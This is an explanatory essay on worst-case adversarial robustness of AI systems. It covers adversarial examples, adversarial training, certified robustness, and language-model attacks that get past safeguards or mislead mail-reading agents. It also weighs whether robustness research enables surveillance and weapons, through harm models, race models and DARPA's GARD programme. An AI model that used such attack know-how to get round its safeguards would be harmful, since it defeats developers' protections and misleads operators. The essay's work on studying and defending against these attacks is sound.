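# Worst-case robustness as an enabler of high-stakes and dual-use AI, and the debate over pursuing robustness research regardless of its uses

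## What is worst-case robustness, and has it been achieved?

Worst-case robustness is how well an AI system performs on the most damaging input that an adversary or an unusual situation could present, within stated limits. The subject took shape in 2013 and 2014, when two groups of researchers independently showed that an attacker can usually make a neural network fail by making a small change to its input. An input deliberately altered to make a model fail is called an adversarial example. In images, the change is often too slight for a person to see. Researchers have since built hundreds of models with defenses against these attacks, but even the best withstand narrowly defined attacks on fairly simple tasks only part of the time.

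Most of this work presents robustness as a matter of safety and security. The work is also dual use, meaning that the same research or system can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, including civilian and military ones. A vision system that nobody can fool would be safer in a car and more useful in a weapon, and armed forces fund some of the research. How much the military use should worry people depends partly on how close researchers are to building such a system.

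### Average case and worst case

The usual way to judge a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, is to count its errors on a large set of ordinary examples. If it errs on one photograph in a thousand, 99.9% accuracy is a fair description for a user whose photographs resemble the test set. An attacker, however, can take a photograph that the classifier gets right, search among slightly altered copies, and submit one that it gets wrong. If every photograph has such a copy, the attacker succeeds every time, even though the classifier still errs on only one ordinary photograph in a thousand.

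Ordinary testing rarely reveals the problem because, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out, damaging changes are easy to compute but seldom arise by chance. The paper plots how an ordinary network's scores change as one small photograph is altered. The network at first scores the correct category comfortably above the others, but that lead vanishes within a distance of about 0.07, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the photograph, a change of that size shifts each value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255.

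Worst-case robustness can be defined only relative to limits on the attacker. An attacker who could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat would change the output of any working classifier. Researchers therefore start with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to change. A common threat model in image research lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. It usually also gives the attacker full knowledge of the model and its defences (the "white-box" setting), because a defence that depends on secrecy fails when the secret gets out.

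### Training against the worst case

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and makes it learn from the attacked examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual mathematical form:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, x is an input, such as an image, and y is its correct label. δ is the change to the input, and S is the set of changes that the threat model permits. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and θ is the model's adjustable parameters. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that most increases the loss for a given input and model. E is the expected value over the inputs and labels that the model will be given. The outer minimum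 is the developer's problem of choosing parameters that make this expected worst-case loss as small as possible. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the maximum.

Even a perfect solution could leave the model vulnerable, because the objective averages over images. An attacker who can choose the image as well as the change will pick the images on which the model is weakest.

In practice, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a search that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the loss. If the search misses the most damaging change, the model trains against something milder than the true worst case. Testing has the same weakness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports test results for several defended image classifiers, including a 2024 model that labels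 69.6% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 48.4% under one standard attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. A better search could lower it further.

### Certified robustness and a worked example

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input within a stated limit will alter a model's output, however hard anyone searches for one that does. One well-known way to obtain it is randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on every copy and takes the most frequent label as the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee of its kind for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

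Let σ be the strength of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change whose total (Euclidean) length is below

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Take σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The difference is 2.56, and a quarter of that gives R of about 0.64.

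Changing the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. To derive the formula for this two-label case, Cohen and colleagues considered the worst classifier that would still give the winning label to 90% of the original cloud, and showed that its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, a shift of 0.5 cuts the winning label's share from 90% to about 61%, and a shift of 0.64 cuts it to 50%, which ties the vote. With any other classifier that has the same starting probabilities, the winning label keeps at least as large a share.

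A radius of 0.64 is small. It lets an attacker change one colour value by about 163 levels, or a thousand values by about 5 levels each. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by less than half a level. The usual test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, allows every value to change by 4 levels, so the total change can have a length of about 6, more than nine times the certified radius.

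The certificate does not cover many other attacks. A rotated or recoloured image, a patch stuck onto the scene or a change of weather can easily exceed the radius while leaving the object recognisable to a person. Tampering with the training data requires a different kind of guarantee, such as the one *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) develops for altered training labels. The certificate also shows only that a prediction is stable, and Brau and colleagues stress that a model which is confidently wrong about an image will remain so within the radius. Because the operator has to estimate pA and pB by sampling, there is also a small chance of error.

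The certifying program may also contain mistakes. Brau and colleagues describe a program that certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits. Researchers who checked the result found adversarial examples inside the supposedly safe radius for a larger share of the digits than that figure allowed.

### Adversaries, unfamiliar conditions and reliability

Robustness to an adversary is different from robustness to unfamiliar conditions, though the two are easily confused. Fog, a dirty lens or an unusual drawing style may cause errors, but none of these adapts to the model's weak points. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on noise, overlaid patterns, pasted objects, image corruptions and artistic renderings. They call these distortions attacks, but the distortions follow fixed recipes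 and do not search for each model's worst case, so the results mainly concern unfamiliar conditions. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the rate at which distortions turned right answers into wrong ones, and a tenfold increase in model size with a fall of 13.4 points. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so it is hard to attribute either fall entirely to one factor. Six human volunteers, tested on one of the overlaid patterns in an easier ten-category task, stayed above 93% accuracy even when the pattern was strong.

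Reliability is how often a system does what its operator intends in the conditions where it is used, whether or not anyone attacks it. A machine that sorts parcels in a locked warehouse can be highly reliable without any worst-case robustness. Where attacks are rare, an adversarially trained model can be less reliable than an ordinary one, because adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. How useful robustness is to an operator therefore depends on how hostile the setting is.

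It also matters which part of a system is robust. For a language model that reads a company's incoming mail, task robustness is the ability to handle the mail properly when a hostile sender has written a message to mislead it. The same model may have safeguards against giving dangerous help, such as trained refusal or a filter on inputs and outputs. Safeguard robustness is the ability of these measures to hold when a user tries to get round them. The hostile sender is an outsider working against the operator, whereas an attack on safeguards typically comes from the user and works against the developer. Task robustness allows AI to be used where people work against it, such as in surveillance of people who try to evade it. Safeguard robustness may let a developer offer a model with dangerous abilities to more people, so it is relevant to release decisions. A target-recognition system may need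 a great deal of task robustness and have no safeguards of this kind.

### Where image models stand

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image models with AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 RobustBench models with undefended ones. The table shows the most robust model in each of the four tests, with accuracies in per cent. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of very small photographs in 10 and 100 categories.

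| Test | Permitted change | Defended model, unaltered images | Defended model, under attack | Best undefended model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels of 255 per value | 93.6 | 75.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | total length 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels of 255 per value | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet | 4 levels of 255 per value | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.00 |

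Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from 46%, which Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017 under a different test, to about 75%. But when an attacker makes changes that a person would barely notice, the best listed model still misclassifies roughly a quarter of these tiny images and more than a third of ImageNet photographs. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and it is unclear whether later work failed to beat it or went elsewhere.

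A rough calculation from the ImageNet figures shows how much the loss of ordinary accuracy matters in practice. Assume that the undefended model gets every attacked image wrong and that all errors are equally harmful. The defended model then makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 16% of the images are attacks. Few civilian systems are attacked nearly that often. This threshold may be a poor guide in a contested setting, because errors that an enemy chooses will do more harm than random ones, and a model known to be easy to fool will attract more attacks.

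More computing power alone seems unlikely to close the gap. Brau and colleagues report that a leading CIFAR-10 model, with 74% accuracy under attack, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. A trend fitted to such models levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations, perhaps a billion times as many. Part of the shortfall may be unavoidable because some altered images fool people too. The projection assumes present methods, so a better one could make it irrelevant.

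Certified models have become larger. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to guarantee 49% accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. The main alternative is to build a network whose output has a known maximum rate of change, so that a single run yields a guarantee without random sampling. These networks used to be small, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to between one and two billion parameters and improved guaranteed accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier networks of the same type. They found that the gains continued as the models grew. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, contains a component whose output has no maximum rate of change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of the older image networks.

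### Why a decade of defences yielded so little, and what follows for language models

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that progress has been slow because the field rewarded better benchmark numbers more than careful testing. Later researchers bypassed more than 50 defences published at leading conferences, often with attack methods that already existed when the defence appeared. Many defences only made damaging inputs harder for a particular search to find, and failed once someone adjusted the search. The paper's conclusion that there has been little measurable progress fits these improvised defences better than it fits adversarial training, whose gains on the RobustBench leaderboard have held up under a common test. The leaderboard also helped improve testing by subjecting models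 to the same attacks and excluding defences that were hard to evaluate.

Language models lack much of what made that remedy possible. A written answer may be partly harmful, or harmful only in some settings, whereas an image label is right or wrong. Researchers have no agreed measure of the distance between two requests, so they cannot state a limit on the attacker as neatly as "8 levels out of 255". They often use another language model to judge the answers, and these judges may do little better than chance on hard cases. Commercial models also change without notice, which makes results hard to repeat. As a result, language models have no single figure comparable to the 62% on ImageNet.

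Published attack success rates can make language models look more robust than they are. Automated attacks often succeed well below 100% of the time, even against models with no defence. In image models, this would suggest robustness, but Schwinn and colleagues argue that in language models it mostly reflects weak attacks, because people still outperformed the automated methods, and one group that combined human ideas with automated search came close to 100%. Their assessment dates from February 2025, and attack methods may have improved since.

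Making models larger does not reliably make them robust either. For the 2024 paper *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, the nonprofit FAR.AI tested small language models on tasks with clear answers, such as telling spam from ordinary mail, while an attacker added ten tokens (short pieces of text) to each message. Without adversarial training, larger models were only slightly more robust, and chance differences between training runs could matter more than a doubling in size. Adversarial training helped the larger models more. After that training, a stronger attack on a film-review task succeeded about half the time against the smaller models and less than 20% of the time against the larger ones. The largest adversarially trained model had about a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so the trend is at best weak evidence about the systems now in use.

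Language gives defenders one advantage, because a filter can examine the meaning of both the request and the answer, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong test results for such filters against harmful requests, although their paper is otherwise pessimistic about defences. However, those results do not show that the model behind the filter will read a misleading document correctly.

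## How could making AI more robust increase harm?

The enabling argument is that robustness research can add to harm by making AI dependable enough for dangerous uses. An AI system that is easy to fool is a poor tool for anyone with opponents, such as an army or a police force looking for people who want to stay hidden.

Some robustness researchers have said that their own work could increase harm. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Reddy, Pant and colleagues tested whether two features of primate eyesight, including the retina's sharper vision at the point of focus, would make image classifiers harder to fool. Both helped against small changes to an image, though less than adversarial training does. Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer, funded part of the research. In a statement on the work's broader impact, the researchers look forward to self-driving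 cars that nobody can mislead and more trustworthy medical imaging. They also warn that robust models could make surveillance "much more difficult to avoid", give authoritarian regimes tighter control over citizens and enable "progress in autonomous weapon systems".

The statement is one paragraph long and contains no evidence for either the hopes or the fears. The fears are easier to judge when the claims they depend on are considered separately.

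### Four premises

The enabling argument needs all of these to be true:

1. Unreliability is the main thing holding back some harmful uses of AI.
2. Methods that make AI robust in research settings also work for those uses.
3. Operators deploy the systems once the weakness is gone.
4. The added deployments do more harm than the better robustness prevents.

Unreliability may not be the main obstacle to using a system. A law, the price of cameras or public opposition can prevent its use however well it works. Unreliability is also no obstacle if operators are willing to accept failures. A police force that faces no penalty for wrongful arrests can use face recognition that often misidentifies people, so better robustness would make little difference to whether it uses the system. The type of unreliability matters too, since defences against an adversary may not help an operator whose cameras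 fail in heavy rain. Weapons are the most important test of the premise that unreliability holds back use, and a later section examines them.

Whether the methods transfer depends on how general they are. Adversarial training uses the same formula whatever the images show. Reddy and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ten kinds of animal, but nothing in their method is specific to animals. But most of these defences cover only slight colour changes, and hiding a truck under netting changes its appearance much more than that. Transfer would matter little if armed forces or security agencies could develop equivalent methods on their own at about the same time.

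Some methods improve robustness and general ability together, and a harmful user would benefit from both. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a 2022 paper on how safety work can go wrong, gives the example of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. This can make a model more robust, more accurate and able to learn from less data. The paper recommends that researchers report effects on both safety and general ability, because a gain on a safety measure can come with a gain in dangerous abilities.

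Even after researchers have removed the weakness, operators may not deploy the system, because robustness leads to deployment only where it removes the last serious obstacle. The robust model may cost too much to train or make too many errors on ordinary inputs. An enemy who can no longer fool the classifier may still be able to jam the radio link. The operator may also have no way to check that the weakness is gone.

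The premise that total harm increases is false if robustness prevents enough failures or sufficiently grave ones, or if most of the uses it adds are beneficial. If a robust system replaces a cruder and deadlier method, its harm should be compared with that method's, and the net effect may be a reduction.

### A simple model of the harm

A small model shows how these premises work together. Let p be the probability that a deployment fails, V the value of the use to the operator, and L the operator's own loss when the system fails. The operator deploys when

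V > pL

Other people's losses do not enter this decision. Let N be the number of deployments, D the harm that a failure does (the failure harm) and M the harm that a deployment does by working as its operator wants (the intended-use harm). Total harm is then

N(pD + M)

Robustness research lowers p, which reduces the harm per deployment. But it also lowers pL, so more operators find the system worth using and N rises. The table shows this for a fall in p from 0.2 to 0.05, with D = 10. All the numbers are illustrative.

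| Intended-use harm (M) | Harm per deployment at p = 0.2 | Harm per deployment at p = 0.05 | When total harm rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 10.5 | Deployments grow by more than about 14% |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | Deployments more than double |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | Deployments more than quadruple |
| −1 (a beneficial use) | 1 | −0.5 | Never, since every added deployment at the lower p helps |

If M = 1 and there are 100 deployments, total harm starts at 300. Better robustness cuts it to 150 if the number of deployments stays the same, but each new deployment adds 1.5, so another 100 bring the total back to 300. When the intended use is harmless, it takes 300 new deployments for total harm to return to its starting level. A robustness method is therefore much more likely to increase harm where the intended use is harmful than where the main danger is malfunction.

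The model includes the intended-use harm M for every deployment, even those that fail. If only working deployments caused this harm, the formula would be N(pD + (1 − p)M). With M = 1, this hardly changes the result. But if M is larger than D, lowering p increases total harm even with no new deployments. M could be larger than D for a system that tracks down dissidents, where a failure may let someone escape.

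How far N rises depends on how many operators were close to deploying. If operators lose L = 20 when the system fails, the fall in p lowers the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile from 4 to 1, so all the growth comes from operators who value the use at between 1 and 4. If they lose little, say L = 2, the threshold falls only from 0.4 to 0.1, and most such operators who wanted the system would already have it. Robustness research would make their systems fail less often without adding many new ones. It would mainly draw in careful operators, who had held back because they had more to lose.

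The failure probability p covers all failures, whether or not an attacker causes them. Adversarial training can therefore raise p where attacks are rare and discourage operators from using the system.

### Do people use up gains in safety?

Economists have long debated risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Most of the evidence concerns cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required safety features such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist Sam Peltzman found that these rules had not reduced road deaths. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers. On his account, extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the benefit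 to people inside them.

Later researchers mostly found a weaker offsetting effect than Peltzman had. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) noted that Peltzman had relied on trends in published death figures and in economic and other variables, while several other researchers had found that seat belts and design standards substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) did find an important offsetting effect, though its estimates were imprecise.

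These studies share a limitation. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) observe that most tests find offsetting behaviour but use aggregate data. Such data can show that deaths outside cars rose after a rule came in, but not whether the drivers with the new equipment caused them.

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning during hard braking so the driver can still steer, and they did well in track tests. Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through improved technical measures?* reports a study that randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without these brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. The overall crash rate was about the same in both groups, although the types of crash differed. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers might have cancelled out the brakes' benefit, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

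The Munich result may have causes other than riskier driving. When the US road-safety agency NHTSA later observed drivers under real-world conditions, those with anti-lock brakes did not drive faster, accelerate faster or press the pedal harder than those without. The British transport research body TRL found more accidents among older men and among women who drove cars with these brakes, and suggested that many drivers were not benefiting from them, perhaps because some could not press the pedal hard enough. If so, the Munich result may owe as much to drivers not using the brakes well as to their taking more risks. Taxi drivers may also respond to better brakes more than ordinary motorists do, since they earn more by finishing trips sooner.

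Overall, the road evidence suggests that people offset part of a safety gain, and occasionally all of it. For a car, a partial offset still leaves the public safer, because ordinary driving is not meant to harm anyone. In the model, M is zero or below, so total harm would increase only if the response more than cancelled the gain. For a harmful use of AI, a much smaller response could increase total harm. In the example with M = 1, deployments have to double, whereas cancelling the fall in failures alone would take a fourfold increase.

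The comparison is limited because the driving studies were about whether existing drivers drove differently, while the enabling argument is mostly about organisations that do not yet use a system at all. These organisations also make fewer and more deliberate decisions than a driver does, and laws or budgets may prevent them from responding to improved robustness.

Harm can also rise because operators act on an estimate of p, which may be wrong. Suppose a new defence convinces them that p has fallen to 0.05 when it is still 0.2. With M = 1, existing deployments are no safer and each new one adds 3 to the total harm, so an ineffective defence could do more harm than an effective one. Such an error is a serious possibility, since researchers have bypassed more than 50 defences after publication.

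Reassurance could affect whole industries as well as single operators. *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper on reading and adjusting a model's internal states, acknowledges that such work may make people less worried about AI that hides its real aims, which may lead developers or countries to race harder to build AI.

### What models of technology races add

Competition gives operators another reason to deploy, because an operator that waits may lose to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a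 disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gains e. The cost is an added probability ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

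εse/μ = ε/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team race removes the risk. At the original level of enmity, letting the two teams see each other's capability raises the chance of disaster from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a close rival can't take many precautions without losing the lead.

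This model explains why competitors neglect safety, but it gives the enabling argument little support. In the model, every team builds its AI no matter how dangerous it is, so a safety improvement can't draw in a team that would otherwise have waited. Research that reduced the advantage of skimping on safety would act much like a higher μ and make disaster less likely.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race between two states that are gradually learning how to build a technology. In each period, either state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt the two of them. Each state considers a disaster worse than losing, and each can see how much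 the other knows.

In this model, making the most powerful version safer lowers the risk each time a state deploys it, but may also lead a state to deploy it when it would otherwise have held back. In one example, enmity is low and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both states can settle on waiting, and they deploy only a safer version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys but the laggard can still hold off. Below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version immediately.

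A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% therefore leads the states to abandon caution. Calculating from the paper's parameter values gives an overall chance of disaster of about 4% in the cautious race and about 17% in the reckless one. Once both states are deploying without restraint, further safety improvements reduce the overall risk. The exact thresholds mean little because they depend on invented parameters and on the assumption that the states settle on the least dangerous stable outcome.

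Stafford and colleagues find, however, that safety improvements are more likely to reduce overall risk when rivals are very hostile to each other. Such rivals are willing to deploy a dangerous technology anyway, so making it safer mostly prevents accidents. But an improvement may tempt moderately hostile rivals to deploy when they would otherwise have waited. This matches the simpler model above, where robustness mainly brings in operators who had held back out of caution.

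Other work partly supports the mechanism. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep racing when the shared risk is low, but not when it is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that, in a simplified race, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Players were also more likely to keep choosing it after both members of their pair had done so. Paid volunteers differ greatly from governments, but the result suggests that fear of losing can outweigh caution.

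Some of the same researchers doubt that a net increase in risk is likely. Trager and four co-authors built a related model, which the group Modeling Cooperation turned into an interactive tool. The group explains in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* that competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, because firms use it to pursue more performance at the same risk. But for total risk to end up higher than before, the breakthrough has to work at every level of performance, and a particular formula has to determine who wins. The group considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. It adds that firms already near the limit of achievable performance have little room to take more risk, so a safety improvement helps them most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems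 can also counteract the pressure to cut corners.

These race models concern failure harm. They include disasters that hurt the competitors but leave out the people a working system is meant to watch or attack. They therefore address whether better safety can increase accidents, which is harder to show than anything the enabling argument requires. If the winner's system also harms outsiders by working well, a breakthrough that speeds up deployment could make the world worse off even if the accident risk stays the same.

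### Does adversarial weakness keep companies from deploying AI?

The theory matters only if operators are holding back because attackers could fool their systems. The available evidence suggests that few ordinary companies are. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites a 2020 study in which only six of 28 companies, from 11 industries, were ready to assign staff to building robust models. It also cites research in which most practitioners were unfamiliar with adversarial attacks, and so could not have been holding back because of them.

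This evidence is indirect because the figure measures willingness to spend on robustness, not how many projects companies cancelled for fear of attack. The 2020 sample is also small, and it predates the spread of language models that read emails and web pages written by strangers, which may give companies more reason to worry.

Raff and colleagues offer an economic explanation for the lack of interest. Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy A, that attackers are behind a share a of its inputs, and that a robust model is less accurate by z. The authors favour the robust model by assuming that attacks always fool the ordinary one, while the robust one makes no more errors on attacked inputs than on others. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth using only when

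z < aA

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacked, a robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate to do as well overall. Current methods usually reduce accuracy by far more than 0.95 points, so the best defended ImageNet model does better than an undefended one only if attackers supply more than about 16% of the images.

Robustness becomes worthwhile at lower attack rates when errors caused by attackers do more damage than ordinary ones. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money or face a court, whereas a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the 16% threshold for the ImageNet models falls to about 2%. At a hundred times the damage, it falls to about 0.2%. An operator with a capable enemy and much to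 lose may therefore want robustness even when attacks are rare.

Training costs also discourage companies from making their models robust. Raff and colleagues estimate that a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train as an ordinary one, and a company that retrains every few months needs that extra computation each time.

The authors then ask which attacks would justify such costs for an average company. The table gives their ratings, which are based partly on their own judgement. "Solvable" means a company can handle the attack with other available techniques.

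| Attack | Attacker can only submit inputs and see answers | Attacker knows some details of the model | Attacker knows everything about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering an input to cause an error | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |
| Extracting training data or copying the model | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Tampering with the training data | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |

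Adversarial examples made with limited knowledge of a model appear to be the only realistic reason to make it robust. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. Someone with full access to a company's systems usually has an easier option. For example, a criminal who could secretly alter a hospital scan to fool a diagnostic model could alter the patient's record instead. Yet robustness researchers commonly test against attackers with full knowledge, so a defence can score poorly in their tests and still be good enough for many companies.

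Companies can often protect a weak model without making it robust. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases that others had described as practical or real-world attacks. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese tax office and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints, in-person registration or cryptographic keys. In another, researchers designed a printed patch that defeats face recognition when worn on a hat. A human operator could crop out the patch, and wearing it might attract attention. Where such simple measures work, robustness research adds little to what an operator can already do, for good or bad purposes.

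An attack on the antivirus program Cylance was harder to deal with. Anyone could obtain the program and study it, and researchers found that adding certain text to a malicious file made the program classify it as harmless. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies, because the attackers had their own copy of the model. Military systems that carry their own models could have the same problem if an enemy captures one.

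Raff and colleagues expect robustness to become more than a minor concern as companies improve their ordinary security, because attacking the model itself may then be the easiest way in. They already advise taking the threat seriously if an organisation offers attackers a large reward, as banks do, if other companies build its models into their own products, or if it is a government or government supplier, whose opponents include other states. Governments also buy the weapons and run many of the surveillance systems that Reddy and colleagues had in mind, so the behaviour of ordinary companies is a poor guide to that of the operators who matter most to the enabling argument.

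## Why do armed forces pay for robustness research?

Armed forces pay for robustness research because they expect opponents to attack their AI. In *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (IEEE Spectrum, 2020), the philosopher David Danks explained why war is so hard for machine learning. Adversarial examples rarely arise by accident, so a civilian operator can often hope that nobody will bother to make one. A military enemy has the time, the skill and a strong reason to make them. It also controls much of what the system will see. Commanders most want to use machines where soldiers would be in the greatest danger, and those places are dangerous largely because the enemy controls them.

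Danks recommended keeping people involved, because the tricks that fool a classifier seldom fool a person. He recognised that this would not always be possible. Intelligence agencies collect far more images and signals than analysts can look at, and a sensor that does its own sorting may discard the original image before anyone can check it. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, repeated much of this argument for a NATO audience and concluded that machine learning had to become more robust before armed forces could use it well against adaptive opponents.

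CSIAC (2022), a US defence information centre, said in a briefing that an AI system "must be shown to be resilient", meaning robust and secured against known kinds of attack, before it can become part of military missions. If armed forces follow that rule, unreliability holds back military AI, as the enabling argument assumes.

### GARD

DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019. In a description quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019), the agency wrote that the field "appears increasingly pessimistic" because good defences might be much harder to design than new attacks. Existing defences worked only against the attacks their designers had in mind. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) set out three objectives: a theory of what makes a model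 defensible, defences that work against many kinds of attack, and a better way to test them. Researchers would start with images and move on to video, audio and systems with several sensors.

The announcement of DARPA's GARD programme focused on civilian dangers, such as a self-driving car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit. Budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) gave a more military justification, that deception could let adversaries "take control of autonomous systems" and that GARD would produce AI "suitable for use in adversarial environments". The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024, when it was due to wind down.

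Civilian organisations did much of the work. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team under a four-year agreement, and IBM, Google Research and the University of Chicago contributed tools. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the agency sometimes funds a field to create a research community where it sees a gap, because defence needs may differ from those of industry. Robustness fits that description, since few companies were willing to assign staff to it.

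DARPA (2021) released four of the programme's products to the public:

- Armory, a platform for running the same attacks against different defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of attacks and defences
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how printed patches fool systems that detect objects
- a Google collection of deliberately flawed defences, on which researchers can practise finding faults

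Bruce Draper, who then managed GARD, compared this openness to cryptography, where public attempts to break a method help improve it. DARPA also considered it critical that defences keep up with known attacks, both for trust in the technology and for "ensuring its eventual use". This is close to the enabling argument, although DARPA meant it as a benefit.

Most of these products help people test defences. Turek said in 2024 that GARD had also built state-of-the-art defences against noise patterns and physical attacks such as stickers. But the state of the art was modest, judging by the RobustBench leaderboard. GARD may have improved on earlier work without achieving, at least publicly, the broad protection it sought.

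### Where one tool went

ART shows how easily this kind of work moves between civilian and military users. IBM started the library in 2018, according to VentureBeat, and DARPA describes its original purpose as sharing work among academics. In July 2020, IBM moved it to LF AI, a Linux Foundation body for open-source AI, and continued to develop it with GARD funding. The library grew to 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules, covering images, tables, audio and video. IBM later put it on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. *IBM Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists no examples of use, so there is less evidence of what civilians have done with ART than of their access to it.

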